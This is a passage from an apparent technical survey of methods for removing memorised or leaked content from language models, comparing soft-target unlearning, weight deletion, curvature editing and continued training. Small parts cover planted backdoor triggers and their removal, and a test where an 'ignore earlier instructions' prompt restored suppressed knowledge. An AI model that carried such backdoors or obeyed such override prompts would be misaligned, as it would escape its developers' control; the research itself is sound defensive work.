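| UNDIAL | 10 | 0.019 | 0.450 | 0.005 |
| UNDIAL | 30 | 0.013 | 0.437 | 0.005 |

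NPO and UNDIAL did about equally well at cutting overlap roughly in half. Beyond that, NPO's text quality collapsed, while UNDIAL lost about 40% of its score and then levelled off. UNDIAL levelled off because, at a strength of 10, a token that started with a probability of 0.90 already has a target of 0.0004, so raising the strength to 30 hardly changes the target.

A fixed reduction treats every token the same, although the most strongly memorised text needs the largest reduction. At a strength of 3, a token with an original probability of 99.9% still has a target of 98%. A strength of 10 lowers that target to 4%, but it also suppresses a token that started at 90% almost completely.

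Dong and colleagues also trained Llama 2 7B to forget the news articles in MUSE. With NPO, the model changed little at first, then briefly moved towards the retrained model before collapsing, whereas with UNDIAL it settled at a stable level. UNDIAL also kept utility above 0.4 through a series of separate removal requests, while utility under the other methods fell close to zero. A stable endpoint is useful because the developer does not have to stop training at exactly the right step, but it is not necessarily the correct endpoint.

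### Unilogit: the current model as teacher

Unilogit needs no setting for the size of the reduction. For a memorised token k, it replaces the logit with

new logit = ln[Σᵢ≠ₖ exp(zᵢ) / (V − 1)],

where zᵢ are the logits of the other tokens. After softmax, the memorised token has a probability of exactly 1/V.

Unlike UNDIAL, it recalculates the target at every step from the model being trained. Vasilev and colleagues reason that if each step brings the model closer to the retrained one, a newer teacher gives a better target. However, a moving target can't correct drift. If training changes the proportions among the other options, the next target includes that change, whereas a fixed target would push the proportions back.

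The evidence favours the moving teacher, at least on news articles. Vasilev and colleagues measured the KL divergence between each method's targets and a retrained model's output on 100 forget-set samples from MUSE. UNDIAL's targets came closer to the retrained model as γ decreased, but never closer than the original model's unmodified output. Unilogit's targets were closer than that output by the end of training. UNDIAL probably did badly because it lowers the probability of every token in a passage, including the many ordinary words that a retrained model would also predict. Unilogit also treats all tokens alike, so its advantage must come partly from its moving teacher. In a separate comparison, a version of Unilogit with the original model as teacher beat UNDIAL but did worse than the standard version.

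The choice of loss also mattered. Vasilev and colleagues use reverse KL, which puts the student's distribution first:

L = KL(student ‖ target) on the forget set + λ × KL(original model ‖ student) on the retain set.

For the token to which the model assigns probability 0.90, in a vocabulary of 32,000, the reverse KL divergence starts at about 9.0, while the forward divergence, with the target first, starts at 2.3. Reverse KL heavily penalises high probability on a token that the target has almost ruled out, and it led to better forgetting at the same level of utility.

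The next table gives some of their results on MUSE's news articles. The two UNDIAL rows use different learning rates, which control the size of each training step. All the repairs include a loss on the retain set.

| | Verbatim overlap | Knowledge of forget set | Privacy leakage | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.6 | 63.3 | −99.8 | 55.0 |
| Retrained | 20.3 | 33.9 | 0.0 | 52.3 |
| NPO | 40.7 | 59.4 | −93.8 | 50.6 |
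| UNDIAL, low rate | 40.8 | 56.0 | −99.8 | 48.6 |
| UNDIAL, high rate | 22.6 | 25.9 | −98.1 | 30.8 |
| Unilogit | 39.4 | 52.4 | −99.8 | 50.9 |

Unilogit offered the best balance of forgetting and utility but was still far from the retrained model. It removed less than half of the excess verbatim overlap and just over a third of the excess knowledge, and a membership attack could still identify the forget set almost perfectly. UNDIAL with the higher rate came close to the retrained model on verbatim overlap but lost over 40% of the model's utility.

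The difference was larger on the famous people in RWKU. Unilogit lowered the score on the targets from 68.4 to 20.4, and the score on related subjects from 77.5 to 65.7. NPO lowered the score on the targets to 19.3, but also lowered the score on related subjects to 60.0. UNDIAL's lowest score on the targets was 56.9, possibly because it reduced token probabilities too little. At a strength of 5, one of those tested, a token with a probability of 99.9% still has a target of 87%.

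Vasilev and colleagues also used Unilogit to remove individual sellers' listings from a model trained on shop data. For a seller with 387 items, it cut the overlap between the model's output and the real listings from 89.3% to 0.2%, while overlap on other sellers' items fell only from 80.8% to 78.2%. They had no retrained model for comparison, but a model that had never seen the listings would probably still share more than 0.2% of their words, so Unilogit may have removed too much. Another run cut the overlap on other sellers' items to 25.8%, so the method still needs careful tuning.

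### SHRED: only the surprising positions

A memorised biography contains punctuation and stock phrases as well as a person's name and birthday, and a retrained model would still predict most of that ordinary language. Dong and colleagues tried a version of UNDIAL that trains only on nouns and named entities, and it preserved text quality better. SHRED, which Hu and colleagues published in May 2026, chooses positions by probability instead of grammar:

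1. Run the original model on a forget-set passage and record the probability of each actual token. Skip the first few tokens, which are hard to predict only because the model has little context.
2. Rank the remaining positions and select the half with the lowest probabilities.
3. At the selected positions, remove the memorised token from the target. At the others, keep the original distribution.
4. Train the model to match the targets at all positions.

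The unselected positions act as anchors that preserve the model's ordinary predictions, so the method needs no retain set. The selection relies on names and dates being less predictable than the words around them, even after the model has memorised the whole passage. This assumption can fail when a private detail is among the best-memorised tokens. For example, once the model has produced a rare first name, it may predict the surname with near certainty. SHRED would then use the surname as an anchor and train the model to keep predicting it.

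A second version also removes the most probable alternatives at the selected positions, until the removed tokens account for 90% of the original probability. Hu and colleagues use this version when the model should lose paraphrases of a fact as well as its exact wording.

| | Before repair | Retrained | SHRED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubble biographies: verbatim recall | 1.000 | 0.119 | 0.113 |
| Hubble biographies: MMLU accuracy | 0.501 | 0.515 | 0.512 |
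| MUSE news: verbatim recall | 0.584 | 0.208 | 0.202 |
| MUSE news: retained knowledge | 0.552 | 0.550 | 0.389 |
| MUSE books: knowledge of forget set | 0.594 | 0.289 | 0.237 |
| MUSE books: retained knowledge | 0.669 | 0.745 | 0.519 |

The Hubble result is the most impressive because those models memorised the biographies during pretraining rather than in a short final round of fine-tuning. On the same biographies, NPO left verbatim recall at 0.964 and SimNPO left it at 0.835, although both also trained on retained data. On the news articles, SHRED moved privacy leakage from −99.8 to −12.2, much closer to the ideal of zero than Unilogit came in its own tests.

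SHRED reduced retained knowledge by about 30% on the news articles, probably because its anchors come from the forget set and so protect the language of those passages but not the facts in other articles. On RWKU, it scored slightly worse on both forgetting and utility than CEU, a method that uses a retain set.

TOFU's combined utility score hides a similar loss. In one comparison, the SHRED model scored 0.66 and the retrained model 0.61, yet the probability of right answers about the remaining invented authors was 0.74 for the SHRED model and 0.99 for the retrained one. The SHRED model scored higher overall because its probability of right answers about real authors was 0.25 rather than 0.07, and the combined score is a harmonic mean, which is sensitive to gains in very low scores. For example, the SHRED model correctly named Khushwant Singh as the writer of *Train to Pakistan*, which the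 retrained model got wrong. This improvement helps users, but it moves the model away from the retrained model that SHRED is meant to imitate.

A single answer can also make a fact look forgotten when part of it remains. The invented author Rajeev Majumdar was born on June 9, 1951. The retrained model gave August 12, 1971, while the model repaired by SHRED gave March 25, 1951. The repaired model got the year right, possibly by chance, and a test for the full date would have missed the matching year.

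Hu and colleagues varied the share of selected positions from 10% to 100% and got the best results at 50–75%. Selecting every position, which is close to what UNDIAL does, made the model forget the most but gave a worse balance between forgetting and utility. Updating all the weights also worked better than LoRA, which produced about as much forgetting but left utility about 8 points lower.

### DUET: a prompted teacher

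A developer can also obtain the target by prompting the original model. *DUET* (Zhong, Yang and Zhu, January 2026) uses as its teacher the original model with an instruction to behave as if it had never known about the Harry Potter books. The student gets the same question without the instruction and is trained to match the teacher's output.

DUET compares the teacher's and student's raw logits instead of their probabilities. It applies a Huber loss to the difference for each of the 1,000 tokens with the highest teacher logits. This loss grows with the square of a small difference but only in proportion to a large one, so a few extreme values do not dominate training. DUET trains on questions only, without going through a full answer token by token. The most likely first words of an answer included names from the books before training, and "None" and "Unfortunately" afterwards.

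Zhong, Yang and Zhu used 100 questions about Harry Potter and 100 on other subjects. The questions total about 2,200 tokens, compared with about 1.44 million in the books. The table shows results for Llama 3.2 3B. The first column is the word overlap between the model's answers and the correct answers to 500 questions about the books.

| | Harry Potter | Other subjects | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 40.0 | 84.3 | 61.5 |
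| Teacher with its instruction | 4.5 | 80.1 | 61.5 |
| NPO with retained data | 33.6 | 80.3 | 59.5 |
| Fine-tuning on written refusals | 37.8 | 75.3 | 60.5 |
| DUET | 6.0 | 78.3 | 61.5 |

DUET came close to matching its teacher, and the effect was harder to undo. When Zhong and colleagues added a prompt telling the model to ignore earlier instructions, the teacher's score rose back to 37.6, while DUET's rose only to 7.3. Fine-tuning on written refusals hardly worked. The full set of logits may be more informative than one fixed reply because it also shows which answers the teacher assigns low probability.

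The retrained model can't be better than the instruction given to its teacher. A short instruction not to answer questions about Harry Potter lowered the Harry Potter overlap score to 10.1. An instruction to refuse every question lowered it only to 25.6 and cut the score on other subjects to 50.5. Even an irrelevant instruction to shorten answers lowered the Harry Potter score to 27.6, so part of a drop in overlap can come from a change in the style of the answers rather than from forgetting. Averaging a prompted teacher with models treated by gradient ascent and NPO did not help, and reduced MMLU accuracy to 45.4%.

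DUET trains the model toward refusal, so it suppresses a topic in the sense described earlier and does not reproduce a retrained model. It suits a developer who wants to ban a subject and can describe it in words, but an instruction cannot easily specify one person's record among thousands of similar ones without repeating the private details.

Refusals may also spread to neighbouring subjects. A model that refuses to discuss Harry Potter might refuse to discuss *Fantastic Beasts* as well. Zhong, Liu and Zhu (2026), in *Harmonizing Multi-Objective LLM Unlearning via Unified Domain Representation and Bidirectional Logit Distillation*, therefore added training questions on neighbouring subjects that the model should still answer. They also extended the loss to cover the student's most probable tokens as well as the teacher's:

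L = difference on the teacher's top tokens + α × difference on the student's top tokens.

The second term fixes a weakness in DUET. The original loss does not directly lower the probability of a forbidden name if the student ranks it first but it is missing from the teacher's list.

### How many tokens to match, and what to retain

DUET and SHRED both match only the most probable tokens, which saves memory and ignores thousands of very unlikely ones. Zhong, Yang and Zhu tested three cut-offs for DUET:

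| Tokens matched | Harry Potter | Other subjects | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.7 | 63.2 | 58.8 |
| 1,000 | 6.1 | 76.3 | 61.5 |
| 5,000 | 9.6 | 74.6 | 59.4 |

One token was enough for forgetting but gave too little guidance about what to preserve. With 5,000 tokens, forgetting and utility both got worse, which Zhong, Yang and Zhu attribute to noise from unlikely tokens.

Truncation needs particular care if the target removes a token completely. SHRED's published formula takes the top tokens after removing the memorised one, then rescales both teacher and student over that list. In the earlier example, the three remaining options have proportions of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in the target. The untrained student has the same proportions once the memorised token is excluded, so the loss at that position would start at zero and the model would learn nothing from it. SHRED did remove content, so the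 code Hu and colleagues ran probably differs from the formula. Anyone reimplementing the method should keep the memorised token in the student's distribution when computing the loss.

Retained examples can compensate for some faults in the target. Without its 100 retained questions, DUET's score on other subjects was 69.3 instead of 78.3, and MMLU accuracy was 55.2% instead of 61.5%. Forgetting was only slightly stronger, with a score of 4.5 instead of 6.0. DUET applies the same loss to both sets of questions, since the instruction about Harry Potter should not change the teacher's answers on other subjects. Most methods instead add a separate term. *Rethinking Supervision Targets for Multimodal LLM Unlearning* (2026), which extends soft targets to models that also process images, minimises

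L = α × KL(target ‖ student) on the forget set + cross-entropy on the retain set.

This form uses hard labels for retained data, so it trains the model to assign higher probability to the right answers on that data. Unilogit's retain term instead holds the model to its original probabilities. Neither accounts for how retraining would change predictions on retained data.

All four soft-target methods update the contaminated model. A later section covers the alternative of training a new model on the corrected outputs.

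## Editing the weights, or diluting the content by further training

Training toward a soft target changes whichever weights the gradient reaches. Researchers have also tried finding and deleting the weights that hold memorised text, or continuing ordinary training on other text until the memorised content fades.

### Finding and deleting the responsible weights

Localisation methods score individual weights or whole neurons by how much they contribute to memorised passages, then set the highest-scoring ones to zero. This changes the model permanently, whereas shortcut-neuron patching replaces values only while the model runs.

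To compare such methods, researchers need models whose memorised content they know. *Mitigating Memorization in Language Models* (Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues, 2024) introduces TinyMem for this purpose, a set of small models with between 418,000 and 9.6 million parameters. Some learn number sequences, such as repeated multiplication by 7, and others learn Wikipedia text. The training data contains two kinds of planted content. "Noise" sequences are ordinary sequences with random errors, and "backdoor" sequences contain a trigger after which one token repeats to the end. A noise sequence counts as memorised if the model, given the first 50 tokens of the clean version, produces the next 50 tokens with exactly the planted errors. A model that never saw the errors would almost never reproduce them, so the target for the share of noise sequences memorised is close to zero.

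The comparison covers 17 methods:

- Three regularisers act during the original training. One makes the weight matrices less sensitive to small changes in their input, one skips the examples with the highest loss, and one gives each example some weights of its own and deletes them at the end.
- Three forms of fine-tuning use corrected versions of the planted sequences, all the other training data, or both.
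- Eleven unlearning methods delete parts of the trained model. Five delete neurons and six delete weights.

BalancedSubnet, one of five methods that Sakarvadia and colleagues introduced, learns which weights to delete:

1. Give every weight a random score.
2. Temporarily remove the K weights with the highest scores.
3. Run the reduced model on memorised and ordinary sequences, and compute L = w × (loss on ordinary sequences) − (1 − w) × (loss on memorised sequences), where w balances the two aims.
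4. Adjust the scores, but not the weights, to reduce L.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for up to 20 passes through the data, then delete the K highest-scoring weights permanently.

Removing a weight is all or nothing, so step 4 has no ordinary gradient. The method uses the straight-through estimator, a standard workaround that computes the gradient as if removal were gradual. Subnet, a simpler version of BalancedSubnet, lacks the term for ordinary sequences and often deletes weights the model also needs for ordinary text.

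The next table gives results for four-layer models with planted noise. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better. The time listed for the regulariser is the time it added to the original training.

| | Multiplication: memorised | Accuracy | Seconds | Wikipedia: memorised | Perplexity | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 34.7% | 97.0% | – | 13.1% | 56.9 | – |
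| Sensitivity regulariser | 0.05% | 96.8% | 14,469 | 16.5% | 57.6 | 2,419 |
| Fine-tuning, corrected sequences | 0% | 87.8% | 3 | 0% | 74.8 | 5 |
| Fine-tuning, other data | 0% | 97.0% | 25 | 0% | 51.7 | 3,647 |
| Deleting the most active neurons | 0% | 87.4% | 0.3 | 0% | 58.9 | 0.6 |
| Subnet | 0.8% | 92.8% | 0.2 | 0% | 60.4 | 0.7 |
| BalancedSubnet | 0.06% | 96.1% | 6 | 0% | 57.2 | 93 |

No regulariser worked reliably. The one in the table prevented memorisation of noise in the multiplication model but not in the Wikipedia model. BalancedSubnet was the best of the unlearning methods, and the only one of the eleven that removed backdoors from the Wikipedia model. Removing them took 15 minutes and raised perplexity from 63.2 to 71.9. The other ten left at least 93% of the backdoors in place.

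Fine-tuning on the other data gave the best performance in both halves of the table, although Sakarvadia and colleagues reject it as too slow. It took only 25 seconds on the multiplication model. It also removed the Wikipedia backdoors in about an hour and lowered perplexity to 57.6. The published times exclude the search for good settings, which covered 72 combinations for BalancedSubnet. On a new model, that search could take longer than the fine-tuning.

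Speed matters more for larger models. Sakarvadia and colleagues also tested Pythia models on passages they had memorised during pretraining. BalancedSubnet cut the share that Pythia 6.9B could recite from 89.3% to 6.5% in under four minutes, while raising perplexity from 19.5 to 22.7. Greedy, which deletes one weight at a time, cut the share to 1.4% but took ten hours and raised perplexity to 34.6. BalancedSubnet deleted roughly 2–10% of the weights in the Pythia models, while most of the other weight-based methods deleted less than 0.01%. Memorised text therefore seems not to be stored in a handful of weights that a developer could cleanly delete.

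### Removing weight components with low curvature

BalancedSubnet needs examples of the text it is meant to remove. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) instead look for parts of the weights that the model uses for only a few passages, without needing to know which passages those are.

The method depends on how the loss responds to small changes in the weights. Near a minimum, moving the weights a small distance t in some direction raises the loss by about ½ht², where h is the curvature in that direction. A step of 0.1 therefore raises the loss by about 0.5 if h is 100, but by only about 0.005 if h is 1. Earlier studies had found that curvature is high around memorised examples, because a slight change to the weights makes the model lose the exact wording.

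Averaging over many passages reverses this pattern. Suppose each of 1,000 passages has a curvature of 100 in its own direction and zero in the other passages' directions. The average curvature in each of these directions is only 0.1. A direction that supports grammar might have a curvature of 5 for every passage, and so an average of 5. Directions with low average curvature are therefore more likely to be specific to individual passages, and these are the ones to remove.

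Computing the curvature exactly is impractical. A matrix with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, and the table of second derivatives for every pair of them has a trillion entries. K-FAC, short for Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, replaces that table with two matrices of a million entries each. The full procedure is:

1. Run the model on about 20 million tokens of ordinary training text. For each weight matrix W, record the values a that enter it and the gradients g of the loss at its output.
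2. Average the products aaᵀ to get a matrix A, and the products ggᵀ to get a matrix G. The approximate curvature is the Kronecker product G ⊗ A, which multiplies every entry of one matrix by every entry of the other.
3. Compute the eigenvectors of both matrices. These are independent directions, and each has an eigenvalue that measures its strength. Call them uᵢ with eigenvalue λᵢ for G, and vⱼ with eigenvalue μⱼ for A.
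4. Rewrite W as a sum of components, W = Σ Cᵢⱼuᵢvⱼᵀ, where Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀWvⱼ. Each component has curvature λᵢμⱼ.
5. Keep the components with the highest curvature until they make up a chosen share of the total. Set the others to zero and rebuild W.

For example, if G has eigenvalues 9 and 1 and A has eigenvalues 8 and 2, the four components have curvatures of 72, 18, 8 and 2. Keeping at least 60% of the total curvature requires only the first component, and keeping 90% requires the first two. Merullo and colleagues kept 60% in two matrices in each of three late layers of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2.

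None of these steps requires a list of memorised items. The text in step 1 is a general sample, and the gradients use tokens drawn from the model's own predictions. But Merullo and colleagues used about 500 known memorised passages to decide which layers to edit, so a developer would need some examples of memorised text for tuning, though not the particular items to be removed.

They trained BalancedSubnet on the same passages, then tested both methods on other memorised passages from the pretraining data and on famous historical quotations. They also tried a simpler edit that uses singular value decomposition (SVD) to find and drop the components that contribute least to the matrix itself, which requires no data.

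| | 7B: passages recited | Quotations recited | Perplexity | 1B: passages recited | Quotations recited | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 | 98.5% | 98.5% | 23.2 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 | 3.0% | 57.0% | 25.4 |
| Curvature edit | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 | 2.8% | 27.7% | 26.5 |
| SVD edit | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.5 | 3.2% | 39.6% | 26.9 |

The curvature edit suppressed far more of the quotations than BalancedSubnet did. This is useful for reducing recitation in general, but it is a fault if the aim is to remove listed items, because a model retrained without 500 passages would still know its famous quotations. The SVD edit did almost as well on the larger model, so the evidence for using curvature comes mainly from the smaller one.

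A model edited with BalancedSubnet also tends to produce nonsense when given memorised text, whereas one edited with the curvature method usually remains fluent. Neither method removes all memorised content. When Merullo and colleagues varied the position of the prompt, the average exact match after the curvature edit doubled from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens. They do not claim full removal and expect that further training could bring some of the text back.

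### What else the curvature edit removes

The effect on other abilities depended strongly on the kind of task. The next table gives the edited 7B model's scores as a percentage of its scores before the edit.

| Kind of task | Score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering from a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Recalling facts without a text | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic and mathematics | 66–74% |
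| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

In a problem about the total number of sheep in three cities, the edited model set out the same reasoning as the original and correctly reached 20 + 80 + 160, but gave the sum as 220 instead of 260. Editing reduced the model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro mathematics from 23.4% to 15.8%, while its accuracy in computer science stayed at about 26%. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model either memorises arithmetic problems or relies on specialised directions for precise calculation, but their results do not settle which.

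Accuracy also fell more on rare facts than on common ones. It hardly changed for the largest city of a country or the lead singer of a band, but fell by 78% for the chief executives of companies. The method therefore removes knowledge supported by only a few training examples, including useful knowledge that was not a target for removal. This also makes it unsuitable for correcting scores on a leaked mathematics benchmark, since they would fall whether or not the model had memorised the questions.

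Merullo and colleagues tested the edit on an image classifier trained on photographs, 10% of which had random wrong labels. The edit cut the share of wrong labels that the model repeated from 81.6% to 3.5%, and the model then gave the true label for 66.5% of those photographs. Accuracy on new photographs rose from 67.0% to 71.7%, but a classifier trained without the wrong labels reached 77.2%. The edit therefore recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the wrong labels.

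### Subtracting a corruption vector

A task vector is the difference between a model's weights before and after fine-tuning on some task. Adding it to a model can supply a skill, and subtracting it can partly remove one. Mozafari, Wani and colleagues (2025), in *Subtract the Corruption*, treat learning from bad data as a task of its own. Their method, CUTS, works without the original training data:

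1. Collect a small proxy set with the same type of corruption, such as new images with random labels.
2. Fine-tune the corrupted model on the proxy set, which strengthens the effect of the corruption.
3. Subtract the old weights from the new ones to get the vector τ.
4. Move the original weights the other way: corrected weights = corrupted weights − α × τ.

If fine-tuning raises a weight from 0.50 to 0.54 and α is 2, the corrected weight is 0.42. The proxy set also determines α. For a trigger that forces the model to give a particular answer, CUTS uses the smallest α at which the trigger works on at most 1% of the proxy images. For random labels, it uses the α at which images with similar internal representations most often receive the same predicted class.

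An image model had an accuracy of 51.9% after training on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, with 60% of the labels wrong. CUTS raised this to 91.8%, compared with 98.4% for a model trained without the mislabelled images. A random vector of the same size had almost no effect, so the vector's direction matters. Fine-tuning on a small, correctly labelled set reached 94.2%, but someone has to supply those labels. CUTS depends on good pretraining. In networks that started from random weights, it closed only 35% of the gap to the clean model on average.

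Mozafari and colleagues tested CUTS only on image classifiers, so their results are not evidence that it works on language models. They cite earlier work that partly removed toxic language by subtracting a task vector, but a leaked benchmark would be harder to remove than a general style like toxicity. If the proxy set were other questions from the same benchmark, the task vector would probably include real skill at that type of question, and subtracting the vector would remove the skill along with the memorised answers.

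### Continuing to train on other text

Deletion and further training can also be combined. In *Leverage Unlearning to Sanitize LLMs*, Boutet and Magnana (2025) reset a random half of the neurons in a model's last layer, then fine-tune it on the original data without training it to predict blacklisted words, though these can still appear as context for other predictions. They report that the models produced far fewer blacklisted terms after a single pass through the data, but they tested only BERT and GPT-2 models with up to 124 million parameters. A word blacklist is also imprecise for private records, because many surnames are ordinary words.

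The simplest approach leaves the model's structure unchanged and relies on forgetting during further training. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues measured this forgetting in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2025, first posted in 2024). Starting from a checkpoint partway through the training of OLMo-7B, they added questions from four benchmarks to the training data. Each question appeared four times, which raised accuracy by an average of 17 percentage points. They then resumed normal training, and 87% of the gain had disappeared after 13% of the remaining training. Two of the benchmarks no longer showed a significant effect, while scores on the other two were still inflated by about 2 points.

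In a smaller model with 124 million parameters, further training removed the effect of leaked questions, even those repeated 144 times. Bordt and colleagues measured training in multiples of 2.5 billion tokens, the amount the Chinchilla guideline recommends for a model of this size (about 20 tokens per parameter). They inserted the questions during the second 2.5 billion tokens. After another 12.5 billion tokens of new text, the model did no better on the leaked questions than on unseen ones.

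Further training has to use new text. When the model trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, forgetting levelled off while the model still did better on the leaked questions. Larger models also need more new text. OLMo-7B, which has 5.9 times as many parameters as OLMo-1B, needed about 5.9 times as many tokens to forget to the same degree.

Weight decay, a standard part of training that shrinks all the weights slightly at every step, helps to explain the forgetting. If γᵢ is the learning rate at step i and λ is the weight decay setting, the share of an old update that remains in the weights after T further steps is

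(1 − γ₁λ) × (1 − γ₂λ) × … × (1 − γ_Tλ).

With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, about 5% of an update remains after 100,000 steps. In the experiments, the models forgot leaked questions faster than this formula predicts, and some forgetting occurred even without weight decay. Bordt and colleagues therefore use the formula as a cautious estimate for models too large to test. It suggests that by the end of training, OLMo-7B had forgotten the data from the first 40% of its training, and Llama 3 405B the data from the first 10%. This is only a heuristic, because early data also influences what a model learns later.

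Repairing a model by continued training takes a lot of computation. For OLMo-7B, it took six weeks on four H100 graphics processors. The method is most practical for a developer who discovers a leak partway through training and already planned to continue.

### Corpus size and timing in the Hubble models

Wei and colleagues extended this work from test questions to books and personal details. The core of their Hubble suite is eight models, one for each combination of two sizes (1 billion and 8 billion parameters), two amounts of training data (100 billion and 500 billion tokens) and two versions of that data. The standard version is filtered web text. The perturbed version is the same text, but inserted between documents are passages from books and Wikipedia, biographies, court cases, chat logs and test questions.

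Wei and colleagues randomly assigned each inserted item to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, with fewer items at the higher counts. Items with a count of zero provide a fair comparison because only chance separates them from the others. They also removed 7,540 web documents that matched the inserted texts, to keep the counts accurate. Together, the copies make up 0.08% of the smaller dataset and 0.016% of the larger one.

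**Corpus size.** Both perturbed 8B models had the same insertions in their training data, but the one trained on 500 billion tokens memorised them less at a given number of copies on nearly every test. Wei and colleagues call this dilution. It has limits, as a loss-based membership test shows. The next table gives the test's AUC (0.5 is chance) for the model trained on 500 billion tokens.

| Copies in training | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
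|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages from little-read books | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Biographies | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| MMLU questions | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A single copy was almost undetectable, but 64 copies were enough for nearly perfect detection. Detection is easier than extraction, so the model may not be able to recite a passage that can be detected. If the effect depends on frequency relative to dataset size, 64 copies in 500 billion tokens correspond to about 1,900 in the 15 trillion tokens used for Llama 3. Passages from a famous novel could plausibly appear that often, which is consistent with Llama 3.1 70B's ability to reproduce the first Harry Potter book.

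Wei and colleagues trained six more 1B models in which the insertions appeared only during one half or one quarter of training. When all the copies came in the first quarter, the final model had not memorised them. When they came in the last quarter, it memorised more than a model with the same copies spread throughout training.

In Bordt and colleagues' models, by contrast, questions whose copies were evenly spaced had the strongest effect, ahead of those that appeared mostly near the end. The experiments may not conflict, because Bordt and colleagues spread all their copies at random and compared questions whose copies happened to fall early or late, while Wei and colleagues put every copy in one quarter.

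Wei and colleagues recommend placing sensitive data early in training. This helps if a developer wants the general benefit of some data without the model retaining its exact wording. If the data has no such benefit, a developer who can identify it well enough to move it could leave it out.

### When dilution is enough

Continued training works best on test questions that appeared a few times, early in training, and never again. Whether exposure has stopped matters more than the number of copies. Bordt and colleagues' small model forgot questions it had seen 144 times because the insertions ended and a long run of new text followed, whereas the 64 copies in the Hubble models' training data kept appearing until the end. A high count is still a risk, since questions with 144 copies kept some effect in *Train Once, Answer All*.

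Well-known text is harder to dilute because new training data is likely to contain more of it, as the scattered song lyrics found in Jha and colleagues' search suggest. A developer would have to filter the unwanted text out of the new data, including quotations and paraphrases, which are hard to find.

It is even less certain that further training removes private details. Bordt and colleagues tested only exact copies of benchmark questions, in models of up to 7 billion parameters, and warn that a model may forget random strings or unique identifiers at a different rate. Wei and colleagues included biographies with such details, and their models also forgot these when the copies appeared only in the first quarter of training. But an average decline across many biographies does not guarantee that a model has forgotten a particular person's record.

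## Limiting the damage to performance on uncontaminated data

Most of the repairs described so far also removed knowledge or skill that the model should have kept. A developer can reduce this damage by using a weaker repair or by choosing better examples of what to preserve. Both methods depend on testing the model on subjects close to the removed content, because its performance on those subjects can fall while its score on a general benchmark stays the same.

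### Answers that both sets support

Suppose a newspaper asks a developer to remove its articles from a model, and one article gives 1932 as the year a bridge opened. An encyclopaedia in the retain set gives the same year. A model retrained without the articles would still answer "1932" some of the time, so a method that stops the model from ever giving that answer removes too much. *DUSK* (2025), a benchmark for this problem, has one set of questions on facts found in both the forget set and the retain set, and another on facts found only in the retain set.

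The minimum error that Cong and colleagues prove, mentioned earlier, applies here. It uses the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one set of answers. If the retrained model gives the suppressed answers a total probability of ρ, and the repaired model gives them at most α, where α is below ρ, then

total variation distance ≥ ρ − α.

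If the retained data support "1932" and its variants at 0.30, and the method forces them down to 0.05, the error is at least 0.25, wherever the freed probability goes. The KL divergence from the retrained model is at least

ρ ln(ρ/α) + (1 − ρ) ln[(1 − ρ)/(1 − α)],

which is 0.32 in this example.

The limit also applies to refusals, because a model trained to refuse has to suppress every other answer. If the repaired model refuses 95% of the time and the retrained model would refuse 20% of the time, the error is at least 0.75.

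Suppressing fewer answers reduces this error, but the model may then express the same content in other words. Cong and colleagues call this the suppression-scope dilemma. Their result covers one question at a time, so it does not address damage to questions the method never targeted. Such damage can occur because all of a model's predictions share the same weights.

### Where the damage falls

Su, Shah and Le (2026), in *PreUnlearn*, measured how far the damage spreads. They sorted Wikipedia passages into ten subjects and made ten forget sets of 50 passages for each subject. They removed each set separately and compared the model's perplexity before and after. They also wrote multiple-choice questions about the passages. The table shows the results for gradient ascent on Llama 3.1 8B.

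| | Forget set | Same subject | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity after removal ÷ before | 5.20 | 3.80 | 2.42 |
| Fall in quiz accuracy | 9.3 points | 3.6 points | 2.9 points |

The damage decreased with distance from the removed content but extended to other subjects. Perplexity followed the same order with NPO and UNDIAL and on a second model, although NPO and UNDIAL changed it much less than gradient ascent did. Plain gradient ascent does not train on retained data, so its results are probably close to a worst case.

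Some forget sets caused more damage than others under identical settings. Su and colleagues predicted part of this variation before removing anything, mainly from the similarity between the forget set and the test passages. For gradient ascent on Llama, their predictors explained between 57% and 71% of the variation on a subject not used to train them. A developer with several possible forget sets could use these predictions to reject the riskiest ones, but would still need to test the repaired model.

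*What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) reports the same pattern for individual items. The model's answers changed most on the retained examples whose internal representations were closest to those of the forget set.

General benchmarks can miss this local damage. Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, removed 25 facts about the 1986 Challenger disaster from Llama 3.2 3B. They wrote questions at 16 distances from the topic, ranging from other facts about the same shuttle, such as the year of its first flight, to unrelated missions and accidents. Two further sets test whether the model confuses questions about the removed facts with questions that are only superficially similar. One set uses the same form, such as how many seconds Usain Bolt took to run 100 metres, and the other uses the same words, such as the depth of Challenger Deep, a point on the ocean floor.

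The next table gives accuracy in per cent. JensUn trains a model to refuse questions about the forget set, and JensUn++ is the improved version that Peleg and colleagues propose.

| | General knowledge | Same form | Shared words | Nearest facts | Distant topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before removal | 86 | 36 | 70 | 44 | 47.6 |
| Gradient ascent plus retain set | 64 | 6 | 42 | 0 | 18.8 |
| NPO | 85 | 26 | 58 | 16 | 38.0 |
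| RMU | 84 | 34 | 56 | 0 | 44.8 |
| JensUn | 88 | 24 | 64 | 0 | 43.2 |
| JensUn++ | 87 | 36 | 70 | 0 | 43.2 |

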